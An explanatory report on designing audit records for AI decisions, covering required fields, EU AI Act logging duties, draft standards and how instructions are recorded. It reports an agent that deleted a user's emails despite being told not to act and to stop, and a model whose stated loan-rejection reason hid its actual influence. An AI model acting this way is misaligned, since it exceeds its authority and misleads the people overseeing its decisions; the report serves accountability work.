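# What an audit record of an AI system's decision should contain, and who should be able to see it

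## What an audit record is, who reads it and what they ask

An audit record is the evidence an organisation keeps about one decision of an AI system, so that someone can later establish what the system decided, on what basis and under whose authority. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that staff then sign. When somebody disputes such a decision, whoever investigates depends largely on what the organisation kept at the time.

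The idea of an audit record is older than AI. Accountants keep an audit trail of the individual transactions behind the totals in a ledger, and the term has a similar meaning in computer security. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events behind an outcome. In this report, an audit trail is the ordered collection of audit records together with the events that link them. A reviewer is anyone who reads a record to judge a decision, and reconstruction means establishing from the record how the decision came about.

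*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who answers for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is the examination of that evidence. An organisation can therefore conduct many audits without achieving accountability if the system didn't produce or preserve the necessary evidence.

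### An invented loan decision

The example used throughout is invented. A person applies to a lender for a €20,000 loan. The lender uses an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and calls other software. The agent misreads the monthly income on the applicant's payslip as €2,400 instead of €4,200. It passes the wrong figure to a scoring model, which returns 0.61, below the threshold of 0.65. The agent considers offering a smaller loan or asking for another document, then recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the recommendation in 40 seconds.

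When someone later runs the scoring model with the correct income, the score is 0.72, which is above the threshold. A replay, which runs the same system again on the recorded inputs, would use the wrong income. It would probably return 0.61 again and make the original score look right.

Nothing malfunctioned after the payslip was read. The scoring model scored the data it received, and 0.61 is below 0.65. The officer's 40 seconds are hard to interpret without knowing what was on the screen. That was enough time to compare the payslip with the extracted figure if they were shown side by side, but an officer who saw only a summary could not have found the error even in an hour.

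### How a record differs from a log, an explanation and a model card

The lender's software would write logs in any case. They might hold the time at which the agent opened the payslip, a success code from the scoring service and the officer's user name next to the word "confirmed". Every entry would be true, and the figure €2,400 might appear in none of them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the difference to purpose. Developers write log entries to help themselves with debugging, at whatever points in the code they choose, and nothing guarantees that the entries are complete or unaltered. An audit record is for an outsider who must work out what happened long afterwards, perhaps with only part of the evidence. Tallam accordingly asks for:

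- the same fields in every record;
- one record for the whole decision, where each subsystem would otherwise keep its own fragment;
- protection that makes later alteration detectable;
- enough structure that a reviewer who has only some of the records can still put limits on what the system could have done.

Official definitions only partly follow this distinction. One definition in NIST's *audit log* entry is "a chronological record of system activities", which includes no test of sufficiency, and another is "documentary evidence of specific events". The trade publication TechTarget uses "audit trail" for a list of events and "decision trail" for a record that also covers the evidence available, what the AI did with it and what the human reviewer saw. An audit record, as the term is used here, includes everything in a decision trail.

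A log can record many events and still be inadequate as an audit record. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries a database, where the log contains the call but neither the query nor the data that came back. A reviewer can see that the agent acted but cannot reconstruct the action. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant step records, compliance with that rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events it contains. For example, if the lender's policy requires the income used for scoring to match the payslip, a reviewer without the extracted figure cannot determine whether the lender complied.

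The necessary fields also tend to be stored in different places. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combined a model's output, the evaluation of rules, the links between systems and the human oversight in a single structure. The survey was used to introduce Solozobov's own format, so the finding deserves some caution. Still, the underlying distinction seems sound, since engineers use monitoring tools to see what happened in a system, while a reviewer wants to know whether the decision process was adequate.

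An explanation written after the event is different again. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a typical example. A machine-learning model made a prediction about a credit application, and a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was instructed to write a letter explaining the resulting refusal. The letter would tell the applicant that the likelihood of credit risk was 70% against a limit of 25%, that the length of the loan was the main factor, and that a term closer to 18 months would improve their chances. The letter is clear and helpful, but Claude took no part in the prediction, so the letter can be no more accurate than the information in Claude's instructions.

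Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible when it merely convinces its readers. People, too, can give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly changed the outcomes of people's choices, and the people still gave convincing reasons for them.

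In the loan case, even a faithful explanation would not be enough. "Your income is too low for this amount" correctly describes what lowered the score, but it is wrong about the applicant. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the €2,400 figure with the payslip, so the record has to preserve both.

General documentation of a model fails for the simpler reason that it does not cover individual decisions. Developers publish model cards, which are short reports on a model's training data, test results and limitations. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that such documents are static and usually describe a model as it stood at one release. A card for the lender's scoring model might give its error rate over thousands of applicants, but it could not contain what the model received about this applicant. The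 audit record should still identify the model version in use so that a reviewer can find the right card.

### What three kinds of system can report about themselves

The loan decision involves three kinds of system, and they leave very different evidence behind.

The comparison of 0.61 with 0.65 is a fixed rule that somebody wrote in advance, and the software can list each rule it applied, with its version and result. Solozobov argues that ordinary recording can capture the whole path from input to outcome in systems that consist only of such rules.

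The scoring model is a predictive model that has learned from past cases to turn facts about an applicant into a number. A record can include its inputs, version and score, but not a list of its reasons, because a neural network or similarly complex model holds no separate representation of the rules it applied or the options it did not choose. Solozobov's response is to record what the system had authority to do instead of its reasoning process, which logging cannot capture. This may concede too much for credit models, since there are ways to estimate what each input contributed. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) uses two of them as its reference. One is to read the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model simple enough that its coefficients explain how it works. The other is SHAP, which divides a prediction into shares and assigns one to each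 input. Either method could show that income weighed heavily against the applicant, but not that the income figure was wrong.

The agent leaves the most text, and its text needs the most care. The software around it can record its instructions, the documents it opened, every tool it called and every result that came back. Many language models also write out intermediate steps while they work towards an answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like a transcript of the reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, advises agent developers to log such reasoning traces, including rejected plans (2026).

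The chain of thought may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes a loan application from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wants $3,064. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English but rejected it when it had frequent grammatical errors and the same finances. The quoted reasoning attributed the rejection to a credit score "too low to approve", although the score was the same in both versions. One pair of applications cannot establish how often this happens, and an omission can have more than one cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports later work suggesting that a model may leave out an influence because it had little room to write.

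*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model generates an explanation of itself by the same process as any other output, without access to information about that process. If so, asking the agent afterwards why it refused the loan produces more text without any new observation of how it reached the decision.

Some of an agent's stated reasons are still easy to check if the record contains the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates and say what a rejected candidate lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the candidate's profile contained the fact the model said was missing. A reader can find such errors by comparing the stated reason with the profile, without a theory of what happens inside the model.

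The activations are a level below the text. They are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Specialists can search them for traces of what influenced an output, but a lay reader can't interpret them, and a lender that rents a model from a provider usually won't receive them.

An audit record should therefore not rely on the agent's account of its own actions for facts that another component can supply. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that promises human approval for every external email. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation of one message, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission for it. Under the firm's policy, the server's record takes precedence. In the loan case, the original payslip and the figure that the scoring model received are this more reliable kind of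 evidence, and together they establish what went wrong.

### Six reviewers and their questions

Reviewers come to the same record with different questions, and a record that satisfies one of them can be useless to the next.

| Reviewer | Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did the lender refuse me, and can I correct anything? | Which income did the lender use? |
| Operator (the staff who run the system) | Is the system working as intended, or will this recur? | Which other payslips did the agent misread? |
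| Internal investigator | Which step failed, and in which version? | Did the fault lie in the reading, the score or the confirmation? |
| Outside auditor | Did the decision comply with stated policy, and can I trust the evidence? | Did anyone have to check the income, and did they? |
| Regulator | Does the organisation keep the system within the law and its intended purpose? | Is a 40-second confirmation effective supervision? |
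| Court | Who is responsible, and what can the parties prove? | What did the officer have on the screen? |

Under US credit law, a creditor that turns a consumer down must tell them the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official interpretation, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulator confirmed in 2022 that creditors using complex algorithms are not exempt. The invented lender works in euros and may owe its applicants something different, but the American wording illustrates a problem that would arise anywhere. "Insufficient income" names a factor the lender did score, but gives the applicant little chance of spotting an error in the income figure. She knows what she earns, so she could spot the error at once if the notice included the figure.

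The internal investigator needs much more than the figure. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage product, and a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint. The bank's risk and compliance staff need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who approved that release. The paper argues that in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

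An outside auditor cannot take the organisation's word for any of this. Nian and colleagues list five questions for that auditor to ask: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The regulator asks most of the same questions but looks for patterns across many decisions, which legal duties to keep logs are partly meant to support. A court has to go furthest because it must determine responsibility, and this is where the record first falls short. Zhao lists both legal responsibility and what an approver understood among the things that cannot be established even when every required record is present. The loan officer's confirmation proves that someone using the officer's account pressed a button, but not that anyone compared the figures.

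### The conflict over detail

More detail would help all six reviewers, but it can do harm in other hands. The payslip is personal data. The scoring model's weights may be a trade secret. A full trace of the agent's work could reveal that it misreads certain payslips, a security weakness that a dishonest applicant might exploit. The lender therefore has to decide how much to keep, from a brief record of the outcome and main reason to a detailed one with full traces, and then who may see it.

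Giving someone access to an audit record takes two steps. Authentication establishes who the reader is. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity describes it as proof that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, bound to an account. Authorisation is the decision about what that person may see or do. The applicant and the regulator might both be authenticated but authorised to see very different documents.

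An organisation can also limit exposure by keeping less of the record in readable form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording what an agent sends to its tools with the sensitive fields redacted. Solozobov would by default replace personal values with a hash, a short string computed from the data, which changes if the data change. Anyone who holds the original document can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct an arbitrary document from a good hash. Nian and colleagues regard privacy as a constraint on how an organisation collects and keeps evidence rather than as a component of auditability.

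The loan case shows how tight that constraint can be, because the income field is both sensitive and the one that contains the error. If the record held only a hash of "2400", the applicant could hash "4200" by the same method and find that the two differ. An auditor who had never seen the payslip would have an intact hash of the wrong number and no reason to suspect it.

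## The fields every record needs

Designers can choose an audit record's fields by starting from the questions reviewers will ask. For each question, they identify the fact that would answer it, the component that has that fact when the decision is made, and the field that will store it. The loan applicant wants to know which income the lender used, so the record needs the figure the scoring model received. The internal investigator wants to know which step failed, which requires the same figure, the payslip it came from, and the name of the component that derived it. A field that doesn't help answer anyone's question probably doesn't belong in the record, particularly if it holds personal data.

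Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, did something similar for software that screens job applicants. Working with developers and compliance staff from a bank, they broke down Articles 9 to 15 and one annex of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, into 94 requirements and 488 questions. They also gave examples of evidence for some of the questions. One question under Article 12, which covers record-keeping, is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs that the system might present a risk. The suggested evidence includes logs of inputs and outputs, and alerts that go off when a fairness measure crosses a set limit. The resulting toolkit is for assessing a whole system, not recording a single decision, but the same method of turning legal duties into questions and then identifying evidence works just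 as well for a single decision.

For the six reviewers of the loan decision, this method leads to a common core of seven fields:

- a decision identifier, which connects the refusal letter, the score and any later complaint to the same decision;
- the time, or in practice several times, because the agent's recommendation and the officer's confirmation are separate events;
- the trigger, meaning whatever set the decision in motion, such as an application, a scheduled review or the output of another system;
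- the inputs, with the source of each;
- the versions of the models, instructions, rules and settings then in force;
- the output;
- whether a person intervened.

The source of an input is easy to get wrong. The €2,400 came from the agent's reading of the payslip, which contains a different number, so entering only "payslip" as the source would be misleading. A reviewer needs to see both the document and the component that read it.

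Each record needs to state which version of the scoring model was used. The lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant complains, and an investigator could not repeat the calculation without knowing the version.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends much the same list to security managers: who or what initiated an action, the model version, times, inputs, outputs, the data and tools the model accessed, and whether each action succeeded. The last field would have been misleading in the loan case, because the agent's reading of the payslip "succeeded" only in the sense that it returned a number. The list also includes "model reasoning", defined as how the model made its decision, which logging software cannot simply copy as it can a version number.

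### The Decision Event Schema

The Decision Event Schema, which Solozobov published in April 2026, is probably the most detailed attempt to turn such a list into a working format. It uses JSON Schema, a notation for stating which fields a data file must contain and what values they may take, so software can automatically reject an incomplete record. Each record covers one decision and has six groups of fields.

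| Group | Main contents | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| `decision_context` | Identifier, type of decision, trigger, active configuration, and each input with its value, source and version | The €2,400 and the agent that extracted it |
| `decision_logic` | Rules applied, model output, how the system combined them, final output, alternatives where available | The score of 0.61, the threshold of 0.65 and the refusal |
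| `decision_boundary` | Other systems that supplied or will use a decision, and the agreed terms for passing data between them | The agent handing the income to the scoring service |
| `decision_quality_indicators` | Confidence, completeness and age of the data, risk level, alerts | Complete data, because every expected input had a value |
| `human_override_record` | Whether a person overrode the system, with details if so | No override |
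| `temporal_metadata` | Time, sequence number, protection against alteration, retention period | The time of the refusal |

Solozobov derived the groups from a theory of how records lose their value in use, and each group addresses one way this happens. For example, the logged context can drift from what the system received, coverage can shrink as engineers connect more systems, and staff can override a system so often that nobody examines the overrides any more. Five of the six needs also appear in earlier work on decision records. Solozobov did not find the sixth, the boundary between systems, as a separate requirement in any source.

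That group is useful in the loan case because the error passed from one system to another, when the scoring service accepted an income that the agent had extracted and nobody had confirmed. The schema can record the quality constraints that two systems have agreed on for the data passing between them. A reviewer could then see whether the lender had agreed that the scoring service would accept only confirmed incomes and, if so, that the agreement was breached.

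Only ten fields are mandatory in every record: the schema version, the decision identifier, the decision type, the logic type (such as rules, a model, a person or a mixture), the output, whether an override occurred, the time, a sequence number, a hash chain that links each record to the previous one, and a label for how complete the record is.

Unlike the common core, this minimum does not include the trigger, the inputs or the model version. The lender could produce a valid record showing that a mixed-logic system refused a loan at a certain time and that nobody overrode it, without recording the income. Solozobov intends these minimal records for routine, high-speed decisions, and advises organisations with high-risk systems to use at least the next level, which captures the inputs. But the paper's validation rules for the fuller levels concern the logic and the risk level, and do not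 list the inputs as mandatory. A lender that adopts the schema should probably add a rule requiring them.

The mandatory field for human involvement has a similar weakness. The loan officer changed nothing, so on the ordinary meaning of "override" the value would be false, as it would be for a refusal that nobody had looked at. It would be better for the core field to record whether a person intervened at all, including by confirming the decision.

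### How the schema compares with older formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting monitoring data from software. It can trace a request from one service to the next, so it would show that the agent opened the payslip, then called the scoring service, and how long each step took. Solozobov judges that it has no place to record the rationale for a decision, the alternatives or the quality of the evidence. The new schema adds these, along with a record of human overrides.

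PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), comes closer. It describes the history of a piece of data as a network of things, activities and the people or software responsible for them. An engineer could use it to record that the agent's reading step derived the income figure from the payslip, which is the link that exposes the lender's mistake. PROV has no standard place for a model's confidence, the reasons for an action or a human override, all of which Solozobov's schema adds. But for the error in the loan case, a well-kept PROV record would have worked about as well.

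The third comparison is with AU-3, a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls (Special Publication 800-53) that covers what an audit record must contain. Solozobov summarises the required contents as the type of event, the time, the source, the outcome and the identity of those involved. The lender could satisfy every item with "credit decision, 10:42, scoring service, refused" and the officer's user name. AU-3 specifies categories of information but no data model, so two organisations can comply with records that have almost nothing in common. The schema adds named fields, permitted values and rules about how fields depend on each other.

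An organisation can build on the logs it already has. The closest existing format that Solozobov found is the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies written rules to requests. The log records an identifier, a time, the version of the rules, the input and the result, which map directly onto part of the new schema.

The schema is still one independent researcher's proposal, and its evaluation was analytical. Solozobov compared it with published formats and used other researchers' reported speeds for other logging systems to estimate how quickly a system could write such records. Solozobov describes these estimates as extrapolations, and a real implementation has yet to be tested. The comparison also uses criteria from Solozobov's own framework, so it is not very surprising that only this schema meets all of them. There is no evidence yet on whether staff would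 fill in the fields carefully or whether reviewers would reach better conclusions with them. On the first question, Solozobov concedes that the fields would be subject to the same decay as any other documentation.

The schema also does not make neural networks less opaque. Solozobov accepts that ordinary logging cannot capture the alternatives or the rules of inference behind a network's output. When a decision comes from a model alone, the list of rules does not apply, and the record describes only the inputs, the model, its output and its confidence. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Solozobov says an organisation would need separate explanation methods to provide it for such models.

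The lender's agent fits the schema even less well than its scoring model does. Solozobov excludes generative systems with open-ended outputs from the current design, and a language model that reads documents and decides what to do next is such a system. The lender could still use the schema for the scoring step and enter the agent's extracted figure as one of the inputs, but it would need another format for the rest of the agent's work.

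### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so notes that staff write up manually would not satisfy the requirement. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists scoring credit applications as a high-risk use.

The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must help the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to monitor it after release. They must also help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it. If the lender bought its scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

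None of these purposes is to explain a single decision to the person affected, and the article gives no general list of fields. A provider could design logs that reveal a rise in refusals among thousands of applicants but do little to explain the decision about any one of them. Solozobov thinks the schema's smallest records satisfy the basic duty of automatic recording, but that identifying risky situations requires more. As the loan case shows, those smallest records can leave out the income.

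Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Help Net Security adds that financial firms can keep the logs as part of the documentation that other rules already require. Six months is short for a loan, because an applicant may learn of the wrong income figure only when a second lender asks about the earlier refusal. By then the first lender may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless the intended purpose or another law requires a longer period.

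Accounts differ on whether Article 12 requires tamper resistance. Solozobov lists it among the requirements. The developer of a log-signing tool, writing in Help Net Security, notes that Article 12 does not contain the word "tamper-proof", but argues that a log someone could silently alter would have no value as evidence. The second account seems the more accurate description of the law, and its practical advice is sensible even allowing for the developer's interest in the matter.

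The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering association, the logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the start and end time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input data;
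- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The list covers, at least in part, four of the seven core fields: time, inputs, output and human intervention. Legislators were able to specify fields here, but they did not do so for credit scoring, so the lender has to work out its own.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to cover high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first applies to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists by purpose, and the second to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Guides from before the summer of 2026,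 including Help Net Security's, still give the old deadline.

### Two standards in preparation

Because the Act defines purposes but leaves the method open, much of the detail will come from technical standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains the roles of two of them. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification for logging in AI systems. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps its own requirements to the articles of the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

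According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would add three kinds of logging trigger to Article 12: routine operation, automated checks of safety or performance, and interventions by people. Logs would also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft gives the most detail on errors: the error code and message, the severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallback, and whether the system notified or escalated to anyone. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the standard does not impose a fixed schema.

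That emphasis suits engineers who need to find out why a system stopped working. It would have helped little in the loan case, where nothing stopped working. The agent returned €2,400 without an error code, and the scoring service accepted it.

The European draft's definition of an event would help more. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European Committee for Standardization, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the lender's procedure expects somebody to compare the extracted income with the payslip, a missing comparison is an event that the system can log. Ordinary software logs rarely contain such entries, because developers usually write code to report what happens.

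The draft would also require providers to match the degree of traceability to the harm they foresee, and to keep reassessing which events to log. Harm here includes interference with fundamental rights, which may be economic. If a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause, which may take far longer than six months. Whether a wrongly refused loan is irreversible is debatable, and may depend on what the applicant needed the money for.

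The draft defines traceability more narrowly than this report defines reconstruction. It requires logs that allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The lender's system could pass that test. It was the approved version, it was assessing a loan application, and it misread a payslip in the way that this version sometimes does. A compliant log might show all of this and still omit the applicant's income.

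Neither standard offers a presumption of conformity yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, later listed the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication. But a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* still listed that text as a final draft, so its publication is unconfirmed. The European version was also still a final draft, according to the DIN entry.

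The European standard is further behind. The Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026) lists the public enquiry on the draft as running from 28 May to 27 July 2026, and CEN's entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If CEN meets that date, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months with the finished text before the duties apply.

### The Singapore Consensus asks for more

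The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but its companion report on AI agents sets a more demanding standard than either the Act or the drafts. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it is running and afterwards. They ask developers to log the inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. The logs should also include reasoning traces that cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it.

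The tool calls would be enough to catch the lender's error, because the call to the scoring service included the income as a parameter. Logging them is an advantage over the Decision Event Schema, which leaves open-ended agents out of scope. The requirement for reasoning traces is harder to meet. A developer can log that the agent opened the payslip, what text it retrieved and what it wrote next. But someone has to infer from this evidence how strongly the payslip influenced the recommendation, because logging software can't record that directly. Google's guidance for secure agents, which the companion report cites as an example of good practice, calls for intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible.

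Bengio and colleagues also say that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This seems to overstate what Article 12 requires, since it explicitly requires only that the trails be automatic.

They also recommend that developers build an interface where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf, and that whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keep the audit trail coherent. The lender would be responsible for the audit trail if it ran that software itself. The interface would not automatically help the loan applicant, because the agent was working for the lender.

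### The core fields for the loan decision

The lender's record might look like this with the core fields filled in. The identifier, times and version numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision identifier | LN-04417, also printed on the refusal letter and attached to every call the agent made |
| Time | 12 March 2026: recommendation shown to the officer at 10:42:10 UTC, confirmed at 10:42:50 UTC |
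| Trigger | The applicant submitted an online application |
| Inputs and sources | Payslip, as uploaded by the applicant; monthly income of €2,400, extracted from the payslip by the agent; loan amount of €20,000, from the application form |
| Versions | Agent's language model 5.1 with instructions 12; scoring model 3.2; lending rules 7, with a threshold of 0.65 |
| Output | Score of 0.61; agent's recommendation to refuse; final decision to refuse |
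| Human intervention | Yes: a loan officer confirmed the recommendation without changes |

The record has no field for the correct income of €4,200, because no component of the system extracted it. It therefore has to include the payslip, or a reliable link to a copy that the lender will keep for as long as the record.

Somebody also has to be able to read the income, which Solozobov's default of hashing personal values would prevent. For inputs that authorised auditors must be able to recover, Solozobov recommends encryption, with a trusted party holding the key. The income and the payslip are clear candidates for encryption.

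The output row has three entries because three components produced a result. If the lender kept only the final refusal, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had followed the score or the officer had overruled a recommendation to approve. With the version numbers, the operator can search for other applications that the same agent processed under the same instructions and check those payslips too.

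When the lender later runs the scoring model with the correct income and obtains 0.72, it should keep the original score of 0.61 on record. The decision was based on that score, and overwriting it would make the refusal impossible to understand. Solozobov's rule for information that arrives after a decision is to add a new record that refers to the original identifier. The new record would contain the corrected income, its source, the score of 0.72 and the time of the recalculation, and anyone who looked up LN-04417 would find both records.

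## Recording what the system was told to do and who authorised it

The version numbers in the loan record identify the instructions and rules in force at the time, but they don't show what these required or who had approved them. A reviewer needs to know both to judge whether the refusal was what the lender had asked for. The governing objective is what the lender instructed or configured the system to achieve in this decision, including any limits. It is rarely set out in one document, because several parties contribute to it at different times.

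### Where the objective comes from

| Source | Who sets it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The model's developer | Date of the published version |
| System prompt | The operator | Exact text sent to the model, version, author, date of last change |
| Business rules and thresholds | The operator's business and risk staff | Version, value applied, reason for that value |
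| Request | The user or another program | Exact text, sender, time |
| Goal passed to a sub-agent | The agent that delegates the work | Exact message, sender, limits on the task |

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) published a version of its specification, the Model Spec, dated 27 October, and *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to another dated 18 December. A lender that rents a model can record which version was public at the time of a decision, but usually only the developer knows how far that version shaped the model's training.

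The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software sends to the model before the task. It is often a template with gaps for details such as the loan amount. The lender can store each version of the template once and keep the inserted values with each decision, as long as it can reconstruct the exact prompt.

The record should explain why a threshold was chosen as well as state its value. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a hypothetical payment whose fraud score falls just below the level that triggers a review, and which later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator has to ask whether the threshold suited that type of payment, so the record needs to include the factors behind it along with the score and the rules applied. In the loan case, the applicant might reasonably ask why someone chose 0.65 over 0.60.

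Recording the exact wording matters most for goals that an agent passes to sub-agents. The agent writes these instructions itself, so nobody at the lender has approved or even seen them.

### Priority and conflict

These sources can contradict each other, so the record should show which one takes precedence. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher level in a conflict. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone, but users or developers can override the defaults. For example, a user's request to be made fun of generally overrides a default policy against abuse. The record therefore has to mark each instruction as a hard rule or a default, because the rank of the person or organisation that wrote it would not be enough to settle that case.

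When two instructions conflict, the record should contain the text of both, the authority level of each, which one prevailed and what decided it. Software that applies fixed rules can log all of this, but when a language model receives conflicting instructions, a reviewer can only infer from the output which one prevailed. Operators can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing a new prompt with the business rules before releasing it, and recording any conflict they find.

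### Linking a configuration to its approval

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a language model from the choice of a base model through training, testing and deployment to monitoring. Each event's record includes identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, so an investigator can search for one deployment and get a timeline of everything that happened to it.

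The trail records human decisions and technical changes in a single sequence. An approval authorises an action, such as a release to more customers. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a person's assurance that something is true, such as that testing was complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. For high-risk systems, the paper suggests a stricter profile in which no deployment may go ahead without an approval that covers it.

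The bank in their mortgage scenario shows why configuration records need to be linked to approvals. Its model risk committee approved the base model and the training data. Engineers then wrote the prompt templates, connected the model to the product catalogue and released the assistant to some of the bank's customers. When a customer complains months later about an unsuitable mortgage, the bank could have a perfect log of prompt versions and the committee's approval, yet be unable to tell whether anyone had authorised that configuration for that group of customers. The committee had approved only the model and the data. An emergency fix made between the release and the complaint would raise the same question. With shared identifiers, investigators can trace the configuration in use on the day to the approval or waiver that covers it, or find that there is none.

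The proposal has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. A trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff. The configuration events contain identifiers for prompt templates but not the completed prompts, which the bank would have to store elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of the software, but they leave the question of how auditors use such trails in practice to future studies.

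### Instructions that change unnoticed

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that users spotted the problem, and that xAI did not explain how the edit was possible or why it went unnoticed at first.

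A version number would have been weak protection here, because someone who evades review is unlikely to update it. It is safer for the software to compute a hash of the prompt text it actually sends and store that hash with every answer. The first answer produced with the altered prompt would then have carried a hash that matched no approved prompt. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and adding further checks on changes to them.

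Even properly reviewed changes can be hard to trace. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated complaints that its coding agent had become worse. Its account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write less. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before its release on 16 April. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April and has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to audit.

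The three changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. An investigator could not determine from a release calendar which settings a particular user had. Each audit record needs the configuration that applied to that decision, including settings outside the prompt.

### Instructions that disappear during a task

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. An instruction that was in the prompt at the start may therefore be missing by the time the agent acts.

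This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting them anyway, despite repeated commands to stop, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction and the agent had lost the instruction, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had also tried beforehand to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files but was not sure she had found them all, so she could not establish which instructions were in force.

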